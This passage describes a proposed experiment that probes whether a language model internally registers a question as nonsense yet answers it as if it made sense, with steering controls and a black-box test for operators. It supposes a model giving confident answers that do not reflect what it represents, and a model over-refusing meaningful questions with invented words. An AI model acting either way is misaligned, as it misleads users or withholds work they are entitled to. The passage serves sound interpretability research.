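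Researchers could start with pairs of questions such as "How long does it take to cool a drink with ice?" and "How long does it take to cool a drink with yesterday?" They would record whether each reply objects to the question, without warning the model that some questions are meaningless. They would then use other sentences, in the same chat template, to find a direction in the model's activations that separates sense from nonsense, and apply it to the questions. The most informative cases would be the meaningless questions that the model answered as if they made sense.

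| Internal signal on these questions | Effect of strengthening the signal | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stronger than on sensible questions | Not informative | The model did not represent the question as nonsense, at least along this direction |
| Clearly stronger | Objections do not increase | The model represented the nonsense, but this signal does not influence the reply |
| Clearly stronger | Objections increase | The signal influences the reply, but something else usually outweighs it |

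Both lower rows would show that a model can represent a question as nonsensical and still answer as if it made sense. The experiment would need two controls. Random directions of the same length should have less effect on the objections, since any large disturbance might make a model say it is confused. The questions should also include unusual but meaningful ones, such as how long it takes to cool a drink with a wet sock. Otherwise the direction might only reflect that a combination of words is rare.

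An operator without access to the weights can run a weaker version of this test by sending the question in one conversation and asking in a new one whether the same question makes sense. If the model answers the question in the first conversation and calls it meaningless in the second, it can recognise the nonsense when asked. It may not have noticed the nonsense in the first conversation, because the operator asked it to look for a fault only in the second.

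The operator could also add a line to the system prompt telling the model to say when a question is meaningless. A large increase in objections would be useful whatever the cause, but the operator should check which questions the model now rejects. The examination question about daps, yaps and baps consists largely of invented words but has an answer, and a model that objects too readily might refuse to work it out.
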